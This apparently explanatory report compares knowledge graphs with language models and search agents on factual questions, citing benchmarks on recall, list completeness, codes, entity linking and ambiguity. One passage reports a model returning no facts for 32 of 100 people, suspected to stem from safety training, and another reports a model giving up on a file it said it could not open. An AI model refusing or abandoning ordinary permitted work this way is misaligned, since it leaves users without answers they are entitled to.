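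On 27 August 2026, Epoch began adding a short instruction to each question. The instruction starts with "This is a guessing game, not a test" and tells the model that there is no penalty for wrong answers. Epoch chose the wording after testing nine candidates, as well as the question with no instruction, on 12 models. Among the models Epoch retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch then withdrew the scores it had measured without the instruction.

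The models' parameters were the same before and after. A closed-book score therefore depends on what the model has learned, which questions it is asked and how strongly the prompt encourages guessing. With exact lookup, if the graph has no university for Hibbett, the query engine will not return one, however the request is worded.

Some models decline to answer more often than others, so excluding unanswered questions can reverse their ranking. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave models 2,104 closed-book questions that five strong open models had all failed but that Wikipedia answers. OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% of all the questions right and its successor GPT-5 got 55.7%. But o3 declined to answer 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions each model attempted, o3 got 58.2% right and GPT-5 got 64.3%.

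### Stored but not remembered

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but failed to produce it. An accuracy score does not distinguish between these cases. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a test called WikiProfile to tell them apart. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

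One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model has stored it, the researchers supply the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and ask the model to continue. A second version adds a direct question to the same text. The model gets eight attempts at each version, and the fact counts as stored if more than half of its gradable answers to either one are right. The researchers use text very close to the model's training data to give it the best chance of reproducing the fact.

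The test for remembering does not include this help. Two differently worded questions ask for the bassist, and two ask in reverse for the band that Paterson formed. The model must answer all four correctly. The researchers ran this second test with and without "thinking", in which the model generates intermediate text before its final answer. They did not allow thinking in the storage test, because a model might then work out an answer it had not stored.

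With 13 models, this came to about 4.5 million answers. The table gives some of the results as percentages of facts.

| Model | Stored | Remembered without thinking | Remembered only with thinking | Stored but never remembered | Not stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
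| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 25–33% of them. (This range is from the paper's introduction; the results section has 26–34%, which fits the table better.) Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not produce directly, at least in models whose training included thinking. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model had not stored.

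The Gemma models differ mainly in size. As they get larger, the share of facts not stored falls from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but never remembered rises from 13% to 32%. The larger models have learned far more, but they fail to recall a good part of the extra knowledge when simply asked for it.

Thinking helps models recall facts, which is surprising because remembering who played bass in a band requires no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to think, it made answers more consistently right. Greater variety among the eight attempts can't explain this, because it would only make at least one right answer more likely. For these models, the researchers favour the view that the intermediate text helps to bring up a stored fact, much as a person might think about a band's early years to recover a forgotten name. Variety seems to be the main effect in the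 Gemma models, which had no such training and thought only because they were prompted to. Thinking made them more likely to get at least one attempt right but less likely to be right nearly every time.

Some of the gap between storing and remembering comes from how they are defined. A fact counts as "stored" if the model passes either of two tests, but as "remembered" only if it passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 95% chance of passing each question, it would pass all four for 81% of the facts. The storage test also supplies around 100 words of context, which may narrow down the answer even though the researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. So the 98% storage figure for Gemini 3 Pro is probably a little too high, and the 72% figure for remembering understates how often it would answer any one of the questions correctly. The large benefit from thinking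 is harder to attribute to the definitions, because the four questions and the pass mark are the same with and without thinking.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) also supports the idea that a model can learn a fact and still fail to produce it. The researchers taught small models the capitals of invented countries, always in sentences like "The capital of X is Y." One model had earlier been trained on other facts in five formats, including questions, while the second had seen only plain statements. Both completed the original sentence almost perfectly. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the first model gave the right capital 97.7% of the time and the second never did. In WikiProfile, however, none of 104 comparisons between a formal and a natural wording showed a significant difference. The commercial models in that test have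 probably seen so many kinds of question that ordinary rewording no longer matters much.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined wrong answers from open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In a substantial fraction of them, they could decode the first token of the right answer from the model's intermediate calculations, although another token got a higher final score. When they forced the first token to be right, most of the full answers were still wrong, so the models may store some facts only partly.

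### Rare facts and reversed questions

The failures to remember fall mostly on two kinds of question that make no difference to a graph.

Calderon and colleagues studied the long tail, the many things that people rarely write about, by comparing facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Thinking reduced that gap to 12.5 points.

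The other kind is the reversed question. GPT-5 passed 82.9% of direct questions about facts it had stored, such as who the bassist was, but only 74% of reversed ones, such as which band he formed. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In a multiple-choice version, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could pick out answers they failed to generate. In a graph, one triple answers both questions, because a query can put the variable in place of either the subject or the object.

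Earlier researchers thought that models had not learned about obscure entities. The best-known evidence comes from *Head-to-Tail* (2023), by Sun, Xu and colleagues. They took DBpedia and databases of films, books and academic work, ranked the entities in each by popularity, and divided them into three groups with equal shares of the total popularity. The groups therefore differed greatly in size, with 99.9% of film titles in the least popular one. The researchers then sampled entities at random from each group and generated 18,171 questions, split equally among the groups.

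GPT-4, the best model tested, answered 31% of the questions correctly. It scored 40% on questions about the most popular subjects, 33% on the middle group and 19% on the least popular. One question asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a more famous novel with the same title.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so its 31% is a poor guide to how accurate current models are, though Gemini 3 Pro also did worse on rare facts. WikiProfile doesn't show that models have now stored the whole long tail, because its "rare" facts come from Wikipedia articles with an opening of at least 50 words, and the researchers chose Wikipedia because models have very likely trained on it. The least popular group in Head-to-Tail includes more than seven million film and television titles, many of which have hardly any text about them anywhere.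 A model may well have never stored the facts about something that obscure, rather than having stored them and failed to recall them. A graph holds a triple about an obscure short film in the same way as one about *Titanic*, provided that somebody has entered it.

### What search adds

Web search makes up for both problems, because the fact no longer has to be in the model's parameters. Tavily, a company that sells a search service for AI systems, reports that its own product got 93.3% of the original SimpleQA questions right using web retrieval. The figure is plausible, since people wrote these questions with web pages in front of them, so the answer is usually online. Some of the remaining 7% may come from flawed questions. Haas and colleagues compared the sources behind 1,218 of the questions and removed 145, mostly because the sources disagreed or the question was ambiguous.

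Search also makes the choice of model less important. In August 2026, the software company Braintrust (2026) compared models with and without access to the same search service. The gap between the best and worst models was 47.9 percentage points without search and 5.6 points with it. Much of the difference between models in a closed-book test therefore comes from how many facts they can produce from their parameters, and a search engine supplies those facts to all of them.

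The FACTS results are similar. Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models a second set of 1,884 questions, this time with a search tool. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 73% correctly, compared with about 31% on the closed-book set. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 76% to 84%, making 3.4 searches per question on average. These differences don't directly measure the effect of search, because the second set's questions were different and harder. Most require several steps, as in finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, and the researchers dropped any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. The same models would probably have done better on questions about a single, well-documented fact.

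Models still give wrong answers when they can search the web. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 87.6% of the questions it attempted in the FACTS search test. Models do particularly badly when a search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful pages. Even leading reasoning models had serious trouble with *SealQA*, a 2025 test made up of such questions. Its makers chose the hardest set because earlier models scored close to zero on it, so it shows how badly models can do but doesn't measure how often they do that badly. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes another difficult case, in which researchers added a false detail to questions about the day's BBC news and models had to notice the error.

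For a single fact that is well documented online, search-assisted models have removed most of the accuracy advantage that a graph had in 2023. These tests can't measure the remaining advantage because none of them ran a graph on the same questions. Head-to-Tail comes closest, but the comparison would be circular because its answers come from databases, and a correct query on those databases would automatically score 100%.

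On the other tests, a graph might do badly. For example, one SimpleQA Verified question asks for the well-known drummer who, in 2004, opened a branch of the restaurant chain Wahoo's Fish Taco in the Californian city of Norco. The answer is Travis Barker. A model with search has a good chance of finding a page that mentions this, while a graph can answer only if an editor added a statement about it. If nobody did, the query returns nothing, which doesn't help the person asking but doesn't give them a wrong answer either.

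## Which questions need a complete list, a count or several joined facts?

A system that is good at single facts can still do badly on questions that ask for a list, a count or a fact that depends on other facts. Hogan and colleagues sort factual questions into five kinds, and in early 2025 they compared search engines, knowledge graphs and language models on each kind.

| Kind | Example | Expected to do best |
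|---|---|---|
| Popular | Who directed the film *Spotlight*? | All three do well |
| Long-tail | Which galaxy is closest to the Sunflower Galaxy? | A specialised graph, if one exists |
| Dynamic | What is Alphabet's share price? | A search engine |
| Multi-hop | Which players in Spain's La Liga came from Asian clubs? | A knowledge graph |
| Analytical | How many members of the US Congress are younger than 50? | A knowledge graph |

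A multi-hop question combines several relations, and an analytical question requires a calculation over a set of facts. The wording alone doesn't show which kind a question is. Hogan and colleagues classify "how many cantons does Switzerland have?" as popular, because many pages state the number. The number of members of Congress under 50 changes as members have birthdays, so finding it usually requires a calculation.

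These ratings were for language models without a search tool. With search, the best models now answer most popular questions correctly, and most long-tail questions too if the fact is on a web page. The graph still does better on obscure facts that are in a database but that nobody has written about.

For dynamic questions, a model with search can use the same fresh pages as a search engine, but more can go wrong. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes daily tests of six such models between 9 and 22 February 2026, with questions based on BBC News reports in six languages. The question has to be free of factual mistakes, the search has to return a page with the answer, and the model has to extract it in the language of the page. A graph that takes in a live feed of share prices or sports scores can be just as current, as Hogan and colleagues note, but somebody has to connect the feed.

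The expectation for multi-hop questions is now the most out of date. In BrowseComp, a test from OpenAI, each question has one short, hard-to-find answer that meets several conditions. To find it, an agent (a model that plans and runs its own series of searches) has to combine facts from different pages. R&D World (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents. Joining facts is therefore no longer much of an obstacle when the question has one answer. But many multi-hop questions need a list, including the one about La Liga and the earlier one about Turing Award winners.

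### Why a list is harder than a single fact

Suppose a list has 200 members, and an agent finds each of them independently with a probability of 0.95. On average it will find 200 × 0.95 = 190. The probability that it finds all of them is

$$0.95^{200} \approx 0.000035,$$

which is about 0.004%, or one chance in 28,500. To have an even chance of a complete list, the agent would need to find each member with a probability of 99.65%.

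If the agent adds no wrong names, its list of 190 has a precision of 100% and a high F1 score of 0.97. How much the ten missing names matter depends on the question. A count will be wrong. The name of the oldest member will probably be right, since there is only a 5% chance that this person is missing. The average age will hardly change if the missing members are typical of the rest.

The calculation assumes that finding one member has no effect on finding another, which is often false. In the ACM Fellows case from early 2025, for example, the assistant named only five of the 201 Europeans on the official list. An agent that opens and reads that list gets nearly all of them at once, while one that misses it finds only the few people mentioned on other pages. Success then depends mostly on whether the agent finds and reads the list, and the list's length hardly matters.

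Test results show the same clustering. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested 20 agents on compiling 228 tables about Korean subjects, each with at least eight rows. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 53.7% on fully correct rows. If errors in different rows were independent, it would complete an eight-row table only about 0.7% of the time (0.537⁸), and a longer one even less often. It completed 19.3% of the tables, so the errors must be concentrated in some of them.

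Jeong also found that larger sets were not harder. Pooled over the agents, the row score was 35.4% for tables of 8 to 15 rows, 31.2% for 16 to 30 rows and 35.0% for longer ones. This is weak evidence against independent errors, because they would also leave the average share of correct rows unchanged and lower only the share of complete tables as tables got longer. Jeong's explanation for the flat scores is that many of the largest sets are sports seasons, which an agent can work through systematically.

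### How complete are the lists that agents compile?

Three recent tests require complete lists. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions in 17 fields. Most need several steps, and many have a list as the answer. One question asks for every country with a population between one and two million, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023.

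*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets 200 tasks in English and Chinese that ask for whole tables. The longest example in the paper, a table of Taylor Swift's concerts from 2010 to 2025, has 533 rows. An answer passes only if every row and every cell is right. Jeong's test is a Korean version of the same idea. One task asks who was elected head of each of 17 provinces in two rounds of local elections, along with each winner's party, age and vote share, and the turnout. The table has 34 rows and 170 cells to fill in, not counting the province and the round.

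OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many models through one service, ran newer models on two of these tests and reported the results in its *WideSearch* (2026) and *DeepSearchQA* (2026). The table below lists the system with the most fully correct answers in each test.

| Test and date | Best system | Score with partial credit (F1) | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA, January 2026 | Gemini Deep Research Agent | 81.9 for list members | 66.1% |
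| DeepSearchQA, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | 77.0% |
| Ko-WideSearch, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 92.8 for members, 53.7 for rows | 19.3% |
| WideSearch, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4 for cells | 22.0% |

Systems have improved quickly since August 2025, when the best one completed 5.1% of the WideSearch tables, or 7% according to the conference version, *WideSearch* (Wong and colleagues, 2026). People working alone completed 20% of a sample of the tasks, so the best models are now about level with one careful person, although the August 2026 figure comes from only 100 tasks and could be off by eight points either way. People who checked one another's work got close to 100%.

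Partial-credit scores can hide a poor answer. One WideSearch task requires a table of six clinics around Fresno, California, with five columns for each, or 30 cells in total. An agent in OpenRouter's test returned three clinics and got 14 of its 15 cells right. Its precision was 93%, its recall 47% and its F1 score 62%. But nothing in the table would show a user that three clinics were missing.

An agent also has to decide when to stop. A query engine stops when it has checked the stored data, but an agent searching the web has no sure way to tell that a list is complete. Gupta and colleagues found that Google's agent listed every correct member but added something wrong in 10.3% of its answers. A list of all eight planets plus Pluto would be an error of this kind. The agent gave only some of the correct members in about 14% of its answers, and none in another 10%.

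Sampling several answers from the agent helps less than one might expect. Gupta and colleagues report that it raised the share of fully correct answers from 67.2% with one attempt to 74.5% with two and 85.7% with eight. If a question counts as solved when any attempt is right, two independent attempts would have reached 89%, so the agent evidently tends to fail on the same questions each time.

More searching helps. In OpenRouter's test with one search service, Claude Opus 5 gave fully correct answers to 34.8% of the DeepSearchQA questions when it could search only once, and to 77.0% when it could search up to 25 times. Jeong concludes that more searching does not produce complete tables, because the agents that searched most had some of the lowest scores. But Jeong compares different models, and the weak ones may search a lot because they aren't finding what they need. OpenRouter's test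 isolates the effect of searching better because it used the same model throughout. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), dividing the work among agents running in parallel raised that model's F1 score on wide searches from 72.8% to 79.0%.

In Jeong's test, finding the members of a set was much easier than filling in their details. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 on membership, but a single wrong age or turnout figure makes a whole row wrong. The membership score is probably too high, though. An AI agent built each reference table, and Jeong kept a table only if a second agent, given just the question, found matching members. This removes unclear questions, but it also removes sets that agents have trouble finding.

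The OpenRouter scores have the opposite bias. The models it tested saw only excerpts from search results and could neither open full pages nor run code. OpenRouter also hasn't tested the models released since August. Developers' own figures are higher. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card reports an F1 score of 95.0 on DeepSearchQA, but an F1 score doesn't determine the share of complete lists. Google's agent had an average F1 of about 47 on the answers it did not get fully right. If Kimi K3 had the same average on such answers, about 91% of its answers would be fully correct. If its failures were mostly near misses and averaged 80, 75% of its answers would be fully correct.

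### Asking a model for everything it knows

Without a search, a model has to produce the list from its parameters. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested this by giving models the name of a person, place or thing and asking them to list all the facts they could about it as triples. The researchers built a benchmark of 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia and used 500 of them to compare 20 models in September and October 2026. They collected each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, from which a language model extracted an average of 110 reference triples per subject. Another model judged whether the texts supported the tested model's triples (precision) and whether those triples covered the reference ones (recall).

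| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.9% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.4% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.9% | 92.8% |

No model produced more than 35% of the reference facts. Most of the better models' output was correct, so the main weakness was missing facts.

Some of this is due to the prompt, which told the models that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts or more, but a less popular one only 5 or 10. A model that followed this guidance would list few facts for most random Wikipedia subjects. When the researchers changed the suggested numbers, GPT-5.4's recall ranged from 20.7% to 27.4%. Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% when it was set to reason for longer, mainly because it returned fewer empty lists and more triples per subject. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski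 suspect is a side effect of safety training.

A model may therefore score low here even if it has learned the facts. Leading models had stored more than 95% of the facts in the WikiProfile test, but that test supplied a specific question or the start of the right article. Here the model also had to come up with the topics. The percentages here are approximate, since the judging model's verdicts matched people's in only 80% of a small sample. The reference texts were also far from exhaustive. In a check on 100 subjects, 20 documents contained only 41% of the information in 200. Recall would probably be lower if measured against everything on record.

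A graph can return every statement it holds about a subject with one short query. If the graph doesn't contain the subject, the query returns nothing. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models about 100 things that do not exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden. GPT-5.4 produced 213 triples covering 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 covering 43.

### Counting and following links in maintenance records

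The comparisons so far measure agents against reference answers, not against a graph. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) compares two ways of giving a model the same data, using 139 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark based on the cooling equipment of a real data centre. A typical question is how many events chiller CWC04009 had in 2019.

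In the benchmark's original set-up, the data are in separate documents and spreadsheets. The model chooses tools, reads the records and works out the answer itself. GPT-4 completed 91 of the 139 tasks this way, or 65%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru converted the data into a graph of about 12,600 nodes, including 6,256 events linked to pieces of equipment. GPT-4 then only had to write a query in Cypher, another graph query language, and put the result into words. The database did the counting and followed the links. With the graph, GPT-4 completed 114 tasks, or 82%, and two later models completed 83%.

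The two results behind the 17-point improvement are not directly comparable, because they were scored with different methods. On the benchmark's own scale for completed tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 with the graph and 0.65 with documents, though different models judged the two results. The first version of the graph system completed only 55% of the tasks, fewer than the document version. It reached 83% after the researchers added example queries, a better description of the data and a second try after errors, all while testing on the same tasks.

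They also develop the graph database they used, and they did not test an ordinary relational database, which can count events just as exactly. They report results for whole groups of tasks, not separately for the questions that need counting or following links. Some tasks need a forecast, which no query over stored records can provide. The paper's 99% figure is for a version with no language model, in which programmers had written the answering routines in advance. In 53 of the 139 tasks, those routines did not query the graph.

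The researchers wrote 40 tasks of their own about links between machines, such as finding what equipment a failure of Chiller 6 would affect. The graph system passed all 40, and GPT-4o without the graph passed 34. GPT-4o used an average of only 632 tokens per task, too few to contain much of the maintenance data, so the pass mark was probably lenient.

The study makes a plausible case for having a program do the counting instead of the model, but it is much weaker evidence that the program has to be a graph database.

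### What if the agent writes code?

An agent doesn't need a graph to compute an exact answer. It can download a table, write a short program and run it. For the DeepSearchQA question about small countries, a program in Python could select the rows like this:

```
data[(data.population >= 1_000_000) & (data.population <= 2_000_000)
     & (data.life_expectancy >= 75) & (data.measles_rate >= 85)]
```

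This is a form of exact lookup. The program checks every row, and running it again on the same file selects the same countries. It leaves out any country with no immunisation figure, just as the graph query left out the invented laureate with no birthplace. Here the omission is correct, because the question excludes countries without data.

Running code would probably have prevented some of the failures in these tests. One DeepSearchQA question asks for the airport codes of major US airports that had moved up a punctuality ranking. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that seemed to contain all the data, replied that it could not open it, and stopped. An agent that could read the file and run a program on it would have had a good chance of answering correctly.

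Mandarapu and Kunkunuru concede that better programming by agents may narrow the gap they measured. They still expect the graph to be faster, citing operations that take less than a tenth of a second. But those operations were routines written in advance. When a model had to write the query, an answer took 6 to 11 seconds on average.

If an agent collects only 190 of 200 names from web pages, its program will give the wrong count. Combining two files can also cause errors. One may call a country "South Korea" and the other "Korea, Rep.", and a program that matches names exactly will leave the country out without warning. The builders of a graph solve this problem once by giving the country an identifier, while an agent has to solve it for every new pair of files. Code therefore gives an agent most of what a graph would when the data is in a single official table, but a graph is more useful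 when the answer is spread over many sources that somebody has already linked.

### Codes that have to be exactly right

A code with one wrong character usually isn't useful, while a list with a few names missing may still be. In the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), E10 is type 1 diabetes and E11 is type 2. In the CAS Registry of chemicals, ethanol is 64-17-5 and methanol, which is poisonous, is 67-56-1.

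Some codes have a built-in check. The last digit of a chemical's registry number depends on the others. For ethanol, one multiplies the remaining digits from right to left by 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adds the results:

$$7 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 + 4 \times 3 + 6 \times 4 = 45.$$

The sum ends in 5, which matches the last digit. This check catches many typing errors, but methanol's number passes it too. If a model gives methanol's number for ethanol, only looking up the number will reveal the mistake.

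Codes are difficult for closed-book models because most are arbitrary and, like the birthdays in Kalai and Vempala's argument, can't be worked out from anything else. A model may well remember the code for ethanol, which appears in many documents, but a rare compound's number may have appeared in its training data once or never. With search, the model can copy the code from a page.

There is little direct evidence on how often models get such codes wrong. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru list invented equipment codes among the failures of the document-based agents, but don't count them. The list tests help little because they accept small differences. Jeong's scoring program, for example, accepts a year in place of a full date, large measurements that are slightly off and partial matches of names. These rules are sensible for a table of airlines or elections but would be useless for a table of drug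 codes.

A graph query compares codes character by character, so CWC04009 never matches CWC04090. This protects against confusing two machines, but it can produce a misleading count. If a model writes a query that counts events for a code that doesn't exist, the database returns 0, and the user may conclude that the chiller had no events. A safer program checks that the graph contains the code before counting.

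## How does each handle ambiguous names and loosely worded questions?

People rarely use a thing's code when they ask about it. They ask who the mayor of Springfield is and expect an answer about the right Springfield, although there are many. The table below shows four ways a question can be unclear or faulty, and a fifth row covers words whose meaning depends on the speaker. The examples about Springfield, Kennedy's death and Congress come from Hogan and colleagues.

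| Problem | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One name for many things | Who is the mayor of Springfield? | Which Springfield? |
| Many names for one thing | Were JFK and Jack Kennedy both presidents? | Both names belong to the same man |
| A vague or shifting relation | What is the biggest company? Where is she from? | Biggest by revenue, market value or staff? From there by birth, citizenship or home? |
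| A false premise | When did John F. Kennedy commit suicide? | An assassin shot him, so no date is right |
| A word that depends on the speaker | How many members of the US Congress are younger than me? | How old is the speaker? |

Questions often leave something out. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) includes instructions for a model that marks the unclear words in a question. One of its examples is "Who won the world cup?", which gives neither the sport nor the year. The instructions also treat a question about an office-holder as unclear if the office has changed hands in the past 20 years or so. That rule suits old test questions, but someone who asks today who runs an agency almost certainly means the current head.

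### What identifiers settle

A knowledge graph gives each Springfield its own identifier, while "JFK" and "Jack Kennedy" can share one, so the stored data is unambiguous. But the question still contains a name, and somebody has to choose the identifier before the query can run.

The alternative is to search by name:

```
SELECT ?city ?mayor WHERE {
  ?city :name  "Springfield" .
  ?city :mayor ?mayor .
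}
```

A knowledge graph query for the mayor of any city named "Springfield" returns a row for every Springfield with a recorded mayor. The user can see that the question was ambiguous and pick the right row.

A question can also leave the relation unclear. "Where is Manuel Blum from?" could become a query for his birthplace, which returns Caracas, or for his citizenship or home. Each query correctly answers a different question, but the result doesn't show that other interpretations were possible. A query for "the biggest company" needs a measure and a date, as well as a common currency if the measure is revenue.

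A graph query contains no information about who "me" is, so a program has to insert the user's date of birth. Hogan and colleagues point out that this is hard to do while protecting the user's privacy. A chatbot may already have the user's age from earlier in the conversation, and otherwise it has to ask the user.

### Entity linking, step by step

Entity linking means deciding which specific thing a name in a text refers to, such as whether "England" in "England beat Scotland at Wembley" is the country or a sports team. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) splits this task between a search program and a language model.

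The search program first collects up to 16 candidate entries whose names or descriptions fit. These might include the country, the national football team and the national cricket team. The program then gives the language model the sentence, with "England" marked, and a title and short description for each candidate. The model outputs the number of the candidate that fits best, or "None of the candidates". Here the words "beat" and "Wembley" point to the football team.

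GPT-5.4-mini got several easy-looking examples like this one wrong. In news reports that clearly described a match, it kept choosing England the country, even though the football team was on the list. For "Asian Cup", it chose the tournament in general when the article was about the 1996 edition.

Linking a name to the wrong entity can be hard to notice because every later step works correctly. If a user asks when England was founded, meaning the football team, a query about the country returns a medieval date instead of a nineteenth-century one. If the user asks for England's captain, a query about the country finds nothing, and the graph appears to be missing a fact.

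With GPT-5.4-mini making the choice, the best version had an average F1 score of 88.5 over nine test sets. If that meant 88.5% of links were right, and errors were independent, a question with two names would have both linked correctly only 78% of the time (0.885²). However, the average includes some deliberately hard names.

Obscure things are easy to link to the right entry if their names are distinctive. GPT-5.4-mini with a simple keyword search scored 97.8 on a set of these names. It scored 74.8 on things that share a name with something more famous. For the shared names, the keyword search ranked the right entry first only 12.3% of the time but included it among the 16 candidates 84% of the time, which let the model correct most of the bad rankings.

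The option to abstain helped less than it could have. The keyword search left the right entity off the candidate list for 9.6% of names. GPT-5.4-mini abstained in only 45% of these cases, on average across the test sets, and linked the name to a wrong entity in the rest. About a quarter of its abstentions were mistakes, because the right entity was on the list.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information for anyone to tell which entity a name refers to. *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (2025) cites a sentence that lists "Justin" among the most popular people on MTV and Twitter, where the name could mean Justin Timberlake or Justin Bieber. In another sentence, "the Isle of Wight festival in 1970" could refer to the festival in general or to that year's edition, and linking the phrase to either is defensible.

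Relations also need to be disambiguated, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) does this with a multiple-choice prompt similar to the one it uses for entities.

### How a model arrives at one reading

A language model can use context to interpret an ambiguous name without choosing an identifier. The surrounding words change the probability of each possible continuation, so if a conversation has been about Abraham Lincoln, a question about Springfield will probably get an answer about the one in Illinois. This often works well and saves the user from picking a city out of a long list, but the reply usually covers one reading without mentioning the others.

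The model may not have learned about the others. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They call the set of answers that are correct under some reading W, and the part of it that a particular model can produce M:

$$W = \{\text{Holloway}, \text{Johansson}\}, \qquad M \subseteq W.$$

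The question is ambiguous because it has two correct answers. But a model that has learned only about the 2016 film has just one of them, Johansson, so it can't warn the user about the other. Larger models had more of the possible answers, but even the best one fell well short of the full set.

To estimate M, Tang and colleagues ask a model several times to list every plausible answer. The model then writes a more precise question for each answer, such as one that names the 1967 film, and answers that question repeatedly. An answer counts only if the model reliably gives it again when asked the precise question. This method estimated M best in seven of twelve combinations of model and test set.

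However, M contains answers, not readings of the question. A model might have learned that there are two films but learned the cast of only one. M would then have one member, but asking which film the user means could still be useful, especially if the model can search for the cast afterwards.

### Do models ask when a question is unclear?

A model given only an ambiguous question almost always answers it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Typically, more than 95% of the replies contained an answer. Claude models asked for clarification most often, in up to about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer, perhaps because a relevant passage makes a question look answerable.

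Su and Cardie also asked the models directly whether each question was ambiguous. Most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, and the researchers conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. This is only partly convincing, because several models also called most of the clear questions ambiguous. Labelling 70% of all questions ambiguous at random would catch about 70% of the ambiguous ones. The models were also fairly old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the newest), and the prompt told them to answer.

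Models do much better with ambiguous questions when they are invited to ask for clarification. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models an ambiguous question and let them ask up to five questions of a simulated user who had one particular meaning in mind. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the intended meaning 84% of the time and asked 1.4 questions on average. K2-V2 almost never asked and found it 39% of the time. More questions do not always help, since K2Think V2 asked four on average but found the meaning only 74% of the time.

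Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the best guess is. Suppose the most likely reading has probability p, and that having to answer a question costs the user a fraction k of the value of a right answer. If the user's reply settles the meaning and the model then answers correctly, asking is better than guessing when

$$1 - k > p.$$

"What did Bernoulli discover?" could refer to several famous members of one family. If three are equally likely, a guess has a 1/3 chance of being right, so the model should ask which one the user means unless the inconvenience of being asked outweighs two thirds of the answer's value. "What is Neymar known for?" is technically ambiguous too, but nearly everyone means the footballer. If that guess is 99% likely to be right, asking is worthwhile only if the inconvenience is less than 1% of the answer's value, so the model should just answer.

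Ta and colleagues removed questions like the one about Neymar and kept only those whose wording shows that they are ambiguous. They also made every reading equally likely. Asking for clarification therefore helps more often in their test than it would in ordinary use, and the results don't show how models handle ambiguity that is hard to spot. Some users are also less cooperative than the simulated one. With a user who gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed 2.0 questions instead of 1.1 and identified the intended meaning 67% of the time instead of 71%. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that most models, especially small ones, ask too few clarifying questions as a conversation gets longer.

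A model can also avoid choosing between readings by answering for each one. For the Jungle Book question, naming both actors takes one sentence and is probably the best reply. This is harder when each reading has a long list of answers. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes questions such as "Which films were directed by one of the cast members of City of God?" Two films have that name, one from 2002 and one from 2011, and their casts are entirely different.

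GPT-5, which could search Wikipedia, had a recall of 71% on questions with no ambiguous names and 48% on questions with one. It gave the exact set of answers for 21% of the first group and 13% of the second. The groups contained different questions, so ambiguity may not explain the whole difference. But it clearly matters, because recall on the ambiguous questions rose by 13 points when researchers had GPT-5 work out the possible meanings of the name before searching.

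In another test, GPT-5 could query Wikidata, the source of the reference answers. Recall on the ambiguous questions fell to 12% and precision fell from 91% to 14%, although a correct query should have done very well. The main cause was faulty queries, including some with the wrong identifier for an entity or relation.

### Do models reject false premises?

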